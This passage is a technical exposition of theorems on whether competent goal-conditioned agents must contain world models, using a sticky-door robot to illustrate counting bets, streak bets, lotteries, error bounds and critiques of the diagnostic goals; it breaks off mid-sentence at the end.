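Whether a device contains a model can depend on which of these definitions we use. Ruffini observes that an ordinary on-off thermostat lacks the model the internal model principle requires, because it has no integrator and lets the temperature cycle around the target. By his own definition it does contain one, because its rule reflects that heating warms the room and that the room responds slowly. Wentworth's theorem doesn't apply, since the thermostat has one fixed task and can read the temperature whenever it acts.

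None of the three results lets an observer work out the plant's transition probabilities from the regulator. Wentworth's result comes closest when the unknown state is a fact about how the plant responds, as with the two kinds of door. After two openings in three pushes, the robot's note implies that the next push will open the door with probability 0.70 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.3, or about 0.51. But to calculate this from the note, the observer must already know that loose doors open on 60% of pushes and stiff ones on 30%.

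## How do an agent's choices reveal its environment's probabilities?

The robot's note about stiff and loose doors is useful only to an observer who already knows how often each kind opens. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer doesn't need that knowledge if the agent is competent at enough different goals. The observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals and works out the transition probabilities from the agent's first move on each.

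### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and fully visible to the agent, with fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions, and a route from every state to every other. It also assumes that the agent follows a deterministic goal-conditioned policy.

Richens and colleagues build their goals from three time words. A simple goal specifies a set of acceptable states and actions, one of which must occur *now*, at the *next* step or *eventually*. For the robot at the sticky door, "now, set the lamp to red", "next, the door is open" and "eventually, push the closed door" are simple goals. A sequential goal is an ordered list of simple goals, and its depth is the length of the list. A composite goal joins sequential goals with "or", so achieving any one of them is enough. Its depth is that of its longest sequential goal. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot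 may either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

Inside a sequence, "eventually" has a strict meaning. If the sequence reads "eventually, push the closed door" and then "next, the door is open", the robot's first push at the closed door has to open it. Otherwise the robot could keep pushing until the door opened, and it would succeed with certainty whether the door was stiff or loose.

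The agent counts as competent if its regret is at most δ on every composite goal ψ of depth n or less:

P(ψ achieved by the agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best chance any policy has of achieving ψ.

The theorem is that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent's regret falls or as the goals get deeper. For any δ below 1, it goes to zero as n grows, so even an agent with high regret must encode an accurate model if its regret stays at that level on very deep goals. The observer doesn't know the true P in the formula, but P(1 − P) is never more than 1/4, so the error is at most 1/√(2(n − 1)(1 − δ)).

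### Ten pushes at the sticky door

Suppose the observer wants to estimate P(open|closed, push), whose true value is 0.3. The observer tells the robot to set its lamp to red or green and then push the closed door ten times, pulling it shut each time it opens. The robot wins with red if the door opens at most k times, and with green if it opens more than k times. It has to choose the color before the first push, and no outcome satisfies both conditions.

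These are the proof's diagnostic goals. The earlier choice between red and green was the same bet with one push and k = 0. Any two actions can serve as the opening move, so the proof works without a lamp.

The observer asks about k = 0, then k = 1, and so on, and notes the colour each time:

| k | Chance of at most k openings (red) | Chance of more than k (green) | Perfect robot | Robot with δ = 0.5 |
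|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | green | green |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | green | green |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | green | either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | red | either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red | red |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | red | red |

A perfect robot bets on "more than 2" and on "at most 3". It switches to red at k = 3, the median number of openings. The observer divides 3 by the ten pushes and gets 0.3.

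That exact match is partly luck. A perfect robot would switch at 3 for any P between about 0.26 and 0.36, so ten pushes can't narrow that range any further. A single answer reveals much less. For example, green at k = 2 shows only that P is at least 0.26.

A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose a colour if that colour's chance is at least half the other's. Only k ≤ 1 and k ≥ 4 force its choice, so it may switch to red at k = 2, 3 or 4, giving the observer an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. It could also choose red at 2 and green at 3, and then the observer uses the first red. If it switches at 3, the observer can conclude only that P is between about 0.20 and 0.42.

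Precision falls in steps as regret increases. The mistake with the smallest regret in the table is choosing red at k = 2, at 0.38. Any robot whose regret is always below 0.38 therefore makes the same choices as the perfect robot, and the observer learns just as much from its switching point, though the guarantee is weaker.

The observer needs only the robot's first move on each goal, so the robot need not make the ten pushes and the observer need not see the door move. The procedure doesn't use δ, which affects only how far the observer can trust the result. To recover the whole environment, the observer repeats the procedure for every state, action and next state. The estimates for an action's possible outcomes may not add up to one. For example, if an action led to three outcomes with probability 1/3 each, ten tries would give an estimate of 0.3 for each, for a total of 0.9.

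### Why the bets isolate one probability

P(open|closed, push) is the only property of the environment that affects the robot's best chance of winning. Suppose the robot needs r openings in m pushes, in a particular order. Between pushes it has to get back to the closed door. In a communicating environment, some route leads there from every state, and each step has a positive chance of working. If a step fails, the robot plans a new route from wherever it ends up. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, the robot gets back with probability 1, so the return trips don't reduce its chance of winning.

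Richens and colleagues must also show that no other policy does better. They imagine giving the robot an extra action that takes it straight back to the closed door. Having this option can't lower its best achievable chance of success. Even with it, the robot must make all m pushes, and the chance that they turn out in the required order is P^r (1 − P)^(m − r). Without the extra action, the robot can achieve the same chance by making its own way back, so this is the maximum.

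There are m!/(r!(m − r)!) possible orders. Multiplying the probability of one order by that number gives the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P. The chance of "at most k" is the sum of these probabilities for r from 0 to k.

Each push takes two sub-goals, one for pushing the closed door and one for the result. The opening move adds another, so a bet on m pushes has a depth of 2m + 1, and the ten-push bet has a depth of 21. Cifuentes counts depth the same way in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The paper uses n for the depth in the theorem but for the number of tries in the proof, which makes it easy to misread. The paper also claims the theorem's bound for every depth above 1, although even a bet on a single push has a depth of 3.

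### Where the error bound comes from

Let X be the number of openings in m pushes and k* the value of k at which the robot switches to red. If the robot picks "at most k*", the regret bound requires P(X ≤ k*) to be at least (1 − δ) times P(X > k*). These two chances add up to one, so

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

One step earlier the robot picked "more than k* − 1", so P(X ≥ k*) has the same lower limit. The limit is 1/2 for a perfect robot, which makes k* a median of X, and 1/3 for a robot with δ = 0.5.

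The number of openings has a mean of mP and a standard deviation of √(mP(1 − P)). By a standard inequality due to Chebyshev, the chance of landing t or more standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²). If k* lies t standard deviations above the mean, then 1/(1 + t²) must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which simplifies to t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The same argument works below the mean. The switch is therefore within √(mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of mP, and dividing by m gives

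|k*/m − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (m(1 − δ)) ).

Substituting m = (n − 1)/2 gives the formula in the theorem. For the door, the bound is 0.14 for a perfect robot and 0.20 for one with δ = 0.5. The largest actual errors are zero and 0.1, respectively.

The inequality holds for any distribution, so it is loose for the binomial. A binomial distribution's median is always within one of its mean, so a perfect agent's error is at most 1/m. Richens and colleagues use a normal approximation to show that the error is of order δ/√n + 1/n for small δ and large n.

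The published algorithm differs slightly from the proof of the general bound. It estimates P as (k* − ½)/m instead of k*/m, which would give 0.25 for the door. The unshifted estimate is safer because, according to the theorem, probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 can be recovered without error, and the shifted estimate doesn't do that.

Lu and colleagues get a sharper bound from a different bet. In their version, red wins if there are exactly r openings and green wins if there are exactly r + 1. A perfect robot switches to red once r + 1 reaches P(m + 1), which is 3.3 for the door. It prefers exactly 3 to exactly 2 (0.27 against 0.23) and exactly 3 to exactly 4 (0.27 against 0.20). This bet locates the most likely number of openings instead of the median, and it places P between 3/11 and 4/11. For δ below 0.5, the error is at most

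1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

The first term falls like 1/m, faster than the 1/√m of the original bound, but the second term doesn't fall. With many pushes, neighbouring counts are almost equally likely, so a robot that picks the wrong one loses very little and can stay within the regret bound. For the sticky door and δ = 0.1, ten pushes give a bound of 0.08 with the new bet and 0.15 with the old one. Beyond about 300 pushes, the old bet gives the better bound.

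### Rare transitions

Suppose one push in a thousand leaves the door half open. The ten-push bet gives an error bound of about 0.01 for this transition. That looks precise, but it is ten times the probability itself. The relative error, which is the bound divided by P, is

√( 2(1 − P) / (P(n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

and this grows without limit as P approaches zero. For a perfect agent, the formula guarantees an estimate within 10% of the truth after 234 tries if P is 0.3, but only after 99,900 tries if P is 0.001.

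Suppose a perfect robot bets on half-openings in ten pushes of a door that stops half way once in a thousand pushes. It shows red at k = 0, since there will probably be none. It would do the same at a door that never stops half way, or at one that does so on 6% of pushes, so the observer records zero for all three. The robot treats the one-in-a-thousand door differently from the door that never stops half way only when the bet covers at least 693 pushes.

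Richens and colleagues infer that agents with limited depth or some regret may need only a sparse model, one that covers the common transitions. How much the model can leave out depends on the bet, though. Their theorem assumes competence on every goal up to the given depth, and some of those goals are much more sensitive to rare events than counting is. For example, suppose red wins if the next push leaves the door half open, and green wins if the next six pushes all open it fully. Green's chance is 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007. At the door that stops half way once in a thousand pushes, red is better, and choosing green has a regret of 0.27. At the door that never stops half way, green is better because red can't win.

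This goal has a depth of only 13, so an agent that keeps its regret below 0.27 on all goals of that depth must treat the two doors differently. A counting bet would need a depth of 1,387 to separate them. At any fixed depth, some transitions will still be too rare to matter, but the error bound for the counting bets doesn't show how rare they have to be.

### Planning, inverse reinforcement learning and the third direction

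Richens and colleagues compare their 2025 theorem with two older problems. Planning means finding a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning means finding the goal, usually as a reward function, from an environment and a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes this as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The 2025 theorem concerns finding the environment from a policy and its goals.

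The comparison helps explain why the theorem needs many goals. Suppose a robot pushes the door whenever it is closed and leaves it alone when it is open. An observer who knows how the door works can conclude that the robot's reward for an open door is at least as high as for a closed one, but not how much higher it is, if at all. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that, in general, an optimal policy in one environment places only linear constraints on the reward function, such as "open is worth at least as much as closed". An observer who can watch the agent in several well-chosen environments can determine the reward function up to its scale and zero point.

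Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) contains a related result about agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. How often such an agent takes each action shows how much it values that action. Observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments is typically enough to determine its reward, apart from an added constant.

In the 2025 theorem, the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A single goal, such as opening the door, is not enough to determine P, just as a single door is not enough to determine the size of the robot's reward. Some goals must also extend beyond the next step, as the result on next-step goals showed.

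The evidence comes from the robot's responses to many goals, so no single response contains the model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the procedure as querying the mapping from tasks to policies. In that paper's setting, nobody tells the agent which task or environment it faces, so any information about the world has to be in its memory. The 2025 theorem doesn't require the agent to remember anything when the observer questions it.

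*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) was a forerunner of the third direction. It studies people who steer a robot by remote control and misjudge how it responds. The method uses a person's actions on known tasks to infer the transition probabilities that the person seems to believe. It assumes that the person acts nearly optimally given those beliefs, even if those beliefs are false.

Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment, which connects the estimate to the true probability. Suppose a robot at the sticky door believes that pushes work 60% of the time. It will bet that more than 5 pushes in ten will open the door, although the real chance of this is 0.05 and the chance of the alternative is 0.95. Its regret is 0.95, so it fails any reasonable test of competence. The observer's procedure would still return 0.6, which accurately estimates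 the robot's belief but is a poor estimate of the real probability that a push opens the door. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem can be adapted to this case. If the agent's regret is low according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, with the same error bound.

### Is there no model-free path?

Richens and colleagues draw several practical consequences from the conclusion that there is no model-free path to general agents. That conclusion removes a main reason for using model-free methods, which was to avoid the difficulty of modelling a complicated world, and favours architectures that learn a model explicitly. It also means that no agent can be guaranteed low regret on deep goals in a part of the world that is too complex or unpredictable to model accurately. They also see a safety benefit, since an observer could extract a model from a capable agent and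 use it to check the agent's plans.

The theorem places no restriction on training, so "no model-free path" does not exclude model-free learning as a possible way to get a general agent. A robot that never trained on prediction could become competent at all the ten-push bets by trial and error. The theorem implies that its policy would then encode the 0.3, but not that the training would fail or take longer than model-based training. The theorem rules out a general agent whose behaviour carries no accurate information about its environment.

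Extracting this information can also take less work than using it. An observer can read the 0.3 from a competent robot in at most ten questions, and fewer by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. Turning a list of transition probabilities into a good policy for deep goals requires planning, which may take a great deal of computation. Richens and colleagues allow for this when they write that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model, and possibly much harder.

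The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the encoded model, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent knows the probabilities in any deeper sense. The procedure can also underestimate what an agent has learned. A robot might store the number 0.3 exactly but make mistakes when it works out the odds for ten pushes, and its lamp would then be a poor guide to the door's probability.

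## Which goals must the agent be able to pursue?

The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that is competent at every goal up to some depth. There are an enormous number of such goals, but the proof uses very few of them, and those few are unusual. The case of an agent with only one goal helps explain why the proof needs them.

### One goal

Suppose the robot at the sticky door earns a point for every step the door is open, and an observer knows that its policy is the best one for this reward. With only two states, the best action in each is whichever is more likely to leave the door open at the next step. The robot pushes in both states, so the observer learns that pushing is more likely than pulling to open the closed door, and also more likely to keep the open door open. These two yes-or-no facts are the two bits that Harwood and colleagues found for an environment of this size.

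The proof for n states and m actions swaps the effects of actions. In any environment where pushing the closed door is best, exchanging the effects that push and pull have on the closed door makes pulling best. This pairs each environment where pushing is best with one where pulling is best, so the two kinds are equally likely if every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. Similarly, any two of the mⁿ policies that depend only on the current state are equally likely to be best. Environments in which two policies tie for best exist but have probability zero. Learning which of the mⁿ equally likely policies is best therefore gives log mⁿ = n log m bits.

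The best policy reveals the same amount of information for every reward that differs between at least two states, whether the agent discounts future reward, adds it up over a fixed number of steps, or averages it over the long run. The amount is also the same for an agent that cares only about the next step, provided it might start in any state. So for a single reward, looking further ahead doesn't make the best policy more informative.

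An environment with 20 states and five actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. The best policy for one reward carries about 46 bits of information about all of them together, or about a fortieth of a bit per probability. This average falls as the number of states grows.

The information can also move an observer's estimate the wrong way. Before seeing the policy, an observer who considers all environments equally likely expects a push to open the closed door half the time. Learning that pushing works better than pulling raises that estimate to 2/3, although the true value is 0.3. The amount of information also depends on what the observer already knew. Harwood and colleagues' result requires a prior that treats the actions alike, and an observer who already knew that pushing works better on this door would learn nothing from the first of the two bits.

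### Every next-step goal

Adding goals of the same kind does not solve the problem, even if the agent is optimal for every next-step goal. For any set of states, such an agent takes the action most likely to put the environment in that set at the next step. According to the second theorem of Richens and colleagues, the only error bound an observer can guarantee from this agent's policy is 1, which holds for any guess.

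The construction in the appendix uses an environment where, in each state, all actions have the same effects. Every action is then optimal for every next-step goal, so any choices the observer sees are consistent with such an environment. The probability of a given transition is the same for every action, but it could be anything from 0 to 1, and the observer cannot narrow it down.

The theorem doesn't depend on exact ties, which Harwood and colleagues could ignore because they have probability zero. Suppose a second door behaves like the sticky door on one try in a hundred, and on the other 99 ends up open with probability 0.9 whatever the robot does. When the second door is closed, pushing opens it with probability 0.894 and pulling with probability 0.891. Pushing is still better, as it is at the sticky door, where the probabilities are 0.3 and 0. Mixing in outcomes that don't depend on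 the robot's action preserves the best action with any number of states, because it adds the same amount to every action's chance of reaching a given set of states. A robot that is perfect at next-step goals can therefore act identically at both doors.

An observer can learn from next-step goals how the actions rank, but the ranking doesn't determine how large the probabilities are. This is also why an agent with a next-step reward can reveal n log m bits without revealing any transition probability to within a guaranteed error.

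### Repetition or known odds

The 2025 theorem requires multi-step goals, but two results by Nayebi show that such goals are neither enough by themselves nor always necessary.

The first concerns bets at even odds, in which the agent says whether some event will happen and wins if it is right. Nayebi's Proposition 1 uses an environment with four states, which we can picture as a coin hidden from a robot under a cup. The coin shows heads with probability r, which is greater than one half. The robot's first action, whatever it is, lifts the cup, and the coin never changes after that. The robot can bet on any event in its future observations, over any number of steps.

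From the moment the cup lifts, the robot will see either an unbroken run of heads or an unbroken run of tails. An event that includes both runs is certain, and one that includes neither is impossible. An event that includes only the run of heads has probability r, and one that includes only the run of tails has probability 1 − r. When r is above one half, the best rule is therefore to bet on an event exactly when it includes the run of heads. A perfect robot bets identically on coins with r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, even when the bets cover a thousand steps, so the observer learns only that r is above one half.

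The red and green bets at the sticky door are also even-odds bets, but they reveal the probability because the robot can close the door and push again, and each push is a fresh trial. Depth is useful in the 2025 proof because it allows this repetition. The coin under the cup gives only one trial, however long the robot looks at it.

Nayebi's Theorem 3 does without repetition by offering lotteries with known odds. Suppose the robot can either push the closed door once, winning if it opens, or draw a ticket from a drum in which a stated share λ of the tickets win. A perfect robot pushes if P is above λ and draws a ticket if P is below it. The observer offers K drums, with λ = (k − ½)/K for k from 1 to K, and estimates P as the share of drums that the robot turns down in favour of pushing. For the sticky door, where P = 0.3, the results are:

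| Number of drums, K | Shares of winning tickets | Drums turned down | Estimate of P | Largest possible error at any door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.005, 0.015, …, 0.995 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.005 |

With one drum, this is again an even-odds bet, and the observer learns only that P is below one half. With K drums, the estimate from a perfect robot is within 1/(2K) of the truth, even though no bet involves more than one push.

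Nayebi proves that, for an imperfect or randomising robot, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average regret over the bets. The error is squared because choosing wrongly against a drum with odds λ lowers the robot's chance of winning by |P − λ|, which is small when λ is near P. To shift the estimate by an amount e, the robot has to choose wrongly against drums up to a distance of about e from P. Averaged over all the drums, these mistakes lower its chance of winning by about e²/2.

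The choice between pushing once and drawing once is as short-sighted as any in Richens and colleagues' second theorem. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because there the observer doesn't know the odds of any action. If the robot had a button that opened the door on exactly one try in four, and the observer knew this, the next-step goal "open the door" would reveal whether P is above or below 0.25. The agent's choices only rank its options, so the observer needs a scale to turn those rankings into numbers. Lotteries provide one directly, but somebody has to supply them and the agent has to know their odds. Repeated trials provide a scale without outside equipment, but they require deeper goals.

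### How few goals are enough?

Richens and colleagues state their theorem for all goals up to a given depth, but they note that the proof needs only about n goals for each transition, one for each threshold in the bet. Nayebi estimates that the whole environment requires on the order of n|A||S|² goals, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. The sticky door has four unknown probabilities, so with ten thresholds for each, the proof needs forty goals.

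But each of these goals is complicated. A bet on ten pushes joins 1,024 sequences with "or", one for every order of openings and failures. Cifuentes calls the number of joined sequences the width of a goal and shows, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, that a width of two is enough.

His bets are about streaks. Red wins if the first r pushes all open the door, and green wins if the first s pushes all fail. The best chances are P^r for red and (1 − P)^s for green. A perfect robot chooses red when P^r is larger, which happens when

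r/s < log(1 − P) / log P.

The right-hand side increases with P. If the observer fixes s and raises r until the robot switches to green, the right-hand side lies between the two neighbouring fractions on either side of the switch, so P lies between the two corresponding values.

At the sticky door with s = 10, green wins with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028:

| Openings needed for red, r | Chance for red | Chance for green | Perfect robot |
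|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.028 | red |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.028 | red |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.028 | green |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.028 | green |

The robot switches at r = 3, so the ratio of logarithms is between 0.2 and 0.3, and P is between about 0.245 and 0.302. The ten-push counting bets gave a wider range, from 0.26 to 0.36.

Streak bets also tolerate mistakes well. Each extra opening multiplies red's chance by 0.3, so the two sides are close for very few values of r. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose either colour only at r = 3, and choosing red there would move the observer's range to between about 0.30 and 0.35. In a counting bet on many pushes, many neighbouring thresholds give nearly equal chances, and the regret bound doesn't constrain the robot's choice at any of them. Cifuentes proves that with streak bets of up to about n pushes, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n for any δ below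 one half. The general bound in the 2025 theorem shrinks only as 1/√n.

Richens and colleagues had already used streak bets in their experiments, in a simplified algorithm that they described as having weaker error guarantees than the counting version. Cifuentes's proof shows that these simpler goals are better than that description suggests.

The drawback is that the robot almost never wins. In the decisive bet at the door, its best chance is below 3%. If green needed a hundred failures in a row, green's chance would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and red's would be similar near the switching point. An observer couldn't check the robot's competence at such goals by letting it try them. The observer would have to calculate its regret from the transition probabilities, which are what the observer is trying to find. In a counting bet, the better side always has a chance of at least one half, so the observer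 can measure the robot's success rate.

### Are the diagnostic goals circular?

Harwood and colleagues find the goals in the 2025 proof unnatural and describe success at them as equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. In effect, they object that the theorem assumes its conclusion. To bet well on whether a door will open more than three times in ten, a robot has to judge how often the door opens, so it is unsurprising that its policy encodes that frequency.

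The charge becomes stronger when we consider the robot's later moves. The bet requires the robot to push the closed door ten times. Suppose it sets its lamp to the right colour, then tosses a coin before each later move to choose between push and pull.

Because the environment is communicating, from every state some sequence of actions has a positive chance of leading to a push of the closed door. A robot acting at random has a positive chance of following that sequence. Since there are finitely many states, there is a number of moves N and a probability c > 0 such that, from any state, the robot makes its next push within N moves with probability at least c. The probability that it hasn't made that push after jN moves is at most (1 − c)^j, which goes to zero as j grows. The robot therefore eventually makes its next push with probability 1, and by the same argument it makes all ten.

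Each of those pushes opens the door with probability P, however the robot got there. The number of openings therefore has the same binomial distribution as for a robot that always takes the shortest way back. Since there is no deadline, the coin-tossing robot does as well as a robot following any plan.

At the sticky door, the coin-tosser needs about 25 moves on average to make its ten pushes, and an efficient robot needs about 13. The difference can be much larger elsewhere. Suppose the way back to the door takes thirty correct moves in a row, with two actions to choose from at each step, and any mistake sends the robot back to the start. A robot that moves at random would need about two billion moves to return once, but its regret would still be zero.

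Cifuentes uses a random policy of this kind in his proof for agents that can't see where they are. He observes that the agent reasons only at the first step and that, apart from P, the goals are independent of the world. He also warns that his result for such agents might be false if they were penalized for taking time. Richens and colleagues left out deadlines because a goal such as reaching a state in exactly three steps would require a high degree of control over the environment.

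One could therefore build a robot that has a list of transition probabilities, works out which side of a bet is more likely to win, and then wanders. It would be perfect at every diagnostic goal but very bad at a task like delivering a parcel by noon. The depth of these goals measures how many times the robot repeats a trial and has little to do with foresight, although Richens and colleagues present the theorem as a result about long-horizon tasks.

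The isolation is deliberate, however. Lu and colleagues define a goal as specific to a transition if the best chance of achieving it depends on that transition's probability and no other. With a deadline, the best chance would also depend on the route back to the door, so the robot's choice of colour would no longer be evidence about P alone.

Defenders reply that a general agent has to handle these goals too. The theorem's premise covers every goal up to a certain depth, and an agent that regularly picks the wrong side of a simple bet has a gap in its abilities. Richens and colleagues call the goals simple either-or navigation tasks and expect many other sets of tasks to support the same conclusion.

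The reply defends the theorem as stated, since a premise about all goals includes the awkward ones. But it doesn't help anyone apply the theorem to an agent known only to be good at errands, repairs and deliveries. That agent's record doesn't show that it would back the right side of a bet on ten pushes, and the proof requires that competence.

These theorems must still depend partly on the choice of goals because, as Nayebi points out, no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Suppose that each goal in some set has a policy that is optimal in both of two environments. An agent that follows these policies performs perfectly and behaves identically in both, so its policy can't be used to tell which environment it is in. A theorem that recovers P must therefore include goals for which the right choice changes as P changes. In that sense every such result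 builds its conclusion into its goals, and the useful question is how ordinary those goals can be.

Ordinary choices do depend on probabilities. The maintenance robot should repair the machine or fetch the engineer, depending on which is more likely to work. But if a repair has five uncertain steps, its chance of success is the product of five probabilities, and the observer learns from the robot's choice only whether that product is higher or lower than the chance of finding the engineer. Many such choices together might determine the individual probabilities, but Richens and colleagues leave it to future work to identify simple tasks that would be sufficient. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) offers some encouragement. It reports extracting an accurate model of a simulated two-jointed arm from an agent trained on just four goals for the position of the arm's fingertip. However, the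 method uses the agent's Q-values, its estimates of future reward for each action, which contain more information than its choices.

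## How good must the agent be?

Even with well-chosen goals, we can learn little about the environment from an agent that pursues them badly. The strictest standard is exact optimality, or zero regret on every goal. A worst-case bound allows regret of up to δ on each goal. Under the average bound that Nayebi uses, the agent can fail completely at some goals if it does well enough at the rest.

A robot with a slightly wrong belief can have low average regret but regret close to 1 on some bets. Suppose it believes that the sticky door opens on 35% of pushes, when the true figure is 30%, and it bets on the number of openings in 1,000 pushes. It shows the wrong colour at 50 of the 1,001 thresholds, from 300 to 349. At threshold 349, it bets on at least 350 openings, which has a probability of about 0.0003, so its regret is above 0.999. Its average regret over all the thresholds is only about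 0.04.

An average is also easier to check than a worst case. A tester can estimate the average from a random sample of goals, but no sample can rule out that the agent does terribly on an untested goal.

Lu and colleagues prove that a deterministic agent without memory eventually exceeds any worst-case regret bound unless it is optimal. They take a goal on which the agent has some regret, say 0.05, and build a deeper goal that requires achieving the first one N times, returning to the starting state in between. The agent's chance of success is at most 0.95^N times the best possible chance, so its regret passes 0.5 after 14 repetitions and 0.99 after 90.

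Errors probably compound like this in many real agents, but the formal result is narrow. Agents of this kind fail at some very shallow goals. For example, at a door without a lamp, they can't "push the closed door, and later pull the closed door", because that requires two different actions in the same state. Their regret is therefore 1 at depth two. The proof also assumes that the agent handles each repetition as it would handle the original goal alone, but a goal-conditioned policy can change with the goal. In principle, an agent with memory could have a regret of 0.05 on one goal and be perfect at all others, including the repeated version.

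### What a coin toss can earn

A deterministic robot must choose one colour. If its regret is at most 0.9 and it shows red, then red's chance of winning must be at least a tenth of green's, which means at least about 0.09. In the ten-push bets at the sticky door, this forces green at k = 0 and red from k = 5 onwards. The robot can show either colour in between, so the observer's estimate could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. But with bets on 1,000 pushes, the same robot's choices determine the probability to within 0.05. This is why the 2025 theorem works for any δ below 1.

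Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose the colour and then makes its pushes. If red wins with probability F, green wins with probability 1 − F, and the robot's chance of success is ½F + ½(1 − F) = ½. No policy's chance of success can exceed 1, so the robot's regret is at most one half on every counting bet, at every door. The same bound holds for any choice between two plans, because tossing a coin gives a chance of success equal to half the sum of the two plans' chances, which is at least half of the larger one.

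The coin-tosser knows nothing about the door, so an observer can't learn about the door from its choices. Cifuentes's theorem for stochastic agents, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, therefore requires δ to be below one half.

A deterministic robot doesn't get the same protection if its designer tosses the coin in advance, once for each goal, and stores the results in a table. Its expected average regret would equal the coin-tosser's, but for some goals the table would contain the losing colour, and the regret on those goals could be close to 1. A worst-case bound therefore excludes this robot and admits the coin-tosser, though both have equally little information.

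If the regret δ is below one half, the observer can use whichever colour the robot shows more often. If that is the wrong colour, the robot is wrong at least half the time, so it has at least half the regret of a robot that always shows that colour. A stochastic agent with regret δ therefore gives the same guarantee as a deterministic agent with regret 2δ. By the 2025 argument, the error for bets on m pushes is then at most √(P(1 − P)/(m(1 − 2δ))).

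Cifuentes uses a different inequality for the last step and gets

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

For 100 pushes at the sticky door, the bounds are:

| Regret bound, δ | Deterministic agent, 2025 bound | Stochastic agent, 2025 bound with 2δ | Stochastic agent, Cifuentes's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.074 |
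| 0.4 | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.109 |
| 0.49 | 0.064 | 0.324 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.145 | none | none |

At low regret, Cifuentes's bound is looser only because of the inequality he chose. When δ is close to one half, it is much tighter than the other bound for stochastic agents, because L grows slowly. For any fixed δ below one half, all three bounds shrink as 1/√m, so an agent that randomises still has a world model, but the recovered model is less accurate.

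Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime, where a randomised method can work with less mathematics than a deterministic one. The observer also has more work to do, because a single answer no longer shows which colour the robot prefers. Distinguishing a robot that shows red 55% of the time from a coin-tosser would take several hundred repetitions. An observer who can read the probabilities directly from the policy doesn't need these repetitions.

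### The cost of a wrong bet

Nayebi starts from a short calculation that works for deterministic and stochastic agents alike. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability u and the worse side with probability v, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse side. Its chance of success is

V = (1 − w)u + wv = u − w(u − v).

The best possible chance is u, so the regret is

δ = 1 − V/u = w × (u − v)/u.

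The agent's regret is the probability that it chooses the wrong bet multiplied by the relative gap between the bets. Its regret is higher if it also carries out its chosen plan badly.

For the bet on a single push, this gives 0.57 for always showing green, as before, and half that for tossing a coin.

In a counting bet the two chances add up to one, so we write them as ½ + d and ½ − d. The formula becomes δ = w × 4d/(1 + 2d). Suppose a robot's regret is at most 0.05. In the ten-push bet with k = 5, where the chances are 0.95 and 0.05, it can show the wrong colour at most about 5% of the time. With k = 2, where the chances are 0.62 and 0.38, the limit rises to about 13%. If the chances were 0.51 and 0.49, the robot could show the wrong colour every time, because its regret would still be only about 0.04.

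A bet near even odds therefore reveals almost nothing about an agent unless its regret is tiny. Similarly, the separation theorem in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* applies only if the agent's shortfall is below a threshold proportional to the difference in value between right and wrong actions.

### From average regret to a model

To estimate P from bets on m pushes, Nayebi adds up the robot's probability of showing green at each threshold from k = 0 to k = m, subtracts one half, and divides by m. For a perfect robot, this matches the estimate from the 2025 algorithm. With ten pushes, the coin-tosser's probabilities add up to 5.5, so the estimate is 0.5 whatever P is.

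For a perfect robot, the sum is the median number of openings. A robot that shows the wrong colour with probability w at some threshold moves the sum by at most w, so the total error in the sum is no more than all the w's added together. The proof bounds that total by dividing the thresholds into two groups at a cutoff d₀:

- Where d is below d₀, the bet is close to even and w could be as high as 1. But these thresholds all lie near the expected number of openings, and there are at most about 2t√(mP(1 − P)) of them, with t = √((1 + 2d₀)/(1 − 2d₀)).
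- Where d is at least d₀, the formula for regret applies, and w is at most the regret on that bet divided by c, with c = 4d₀/(1 + 2d₀).

Dividing by m and averaging over every combination of state, action and next state gives Nayebi's first theorem. If the average regret over all these bets is at most δ̄, then

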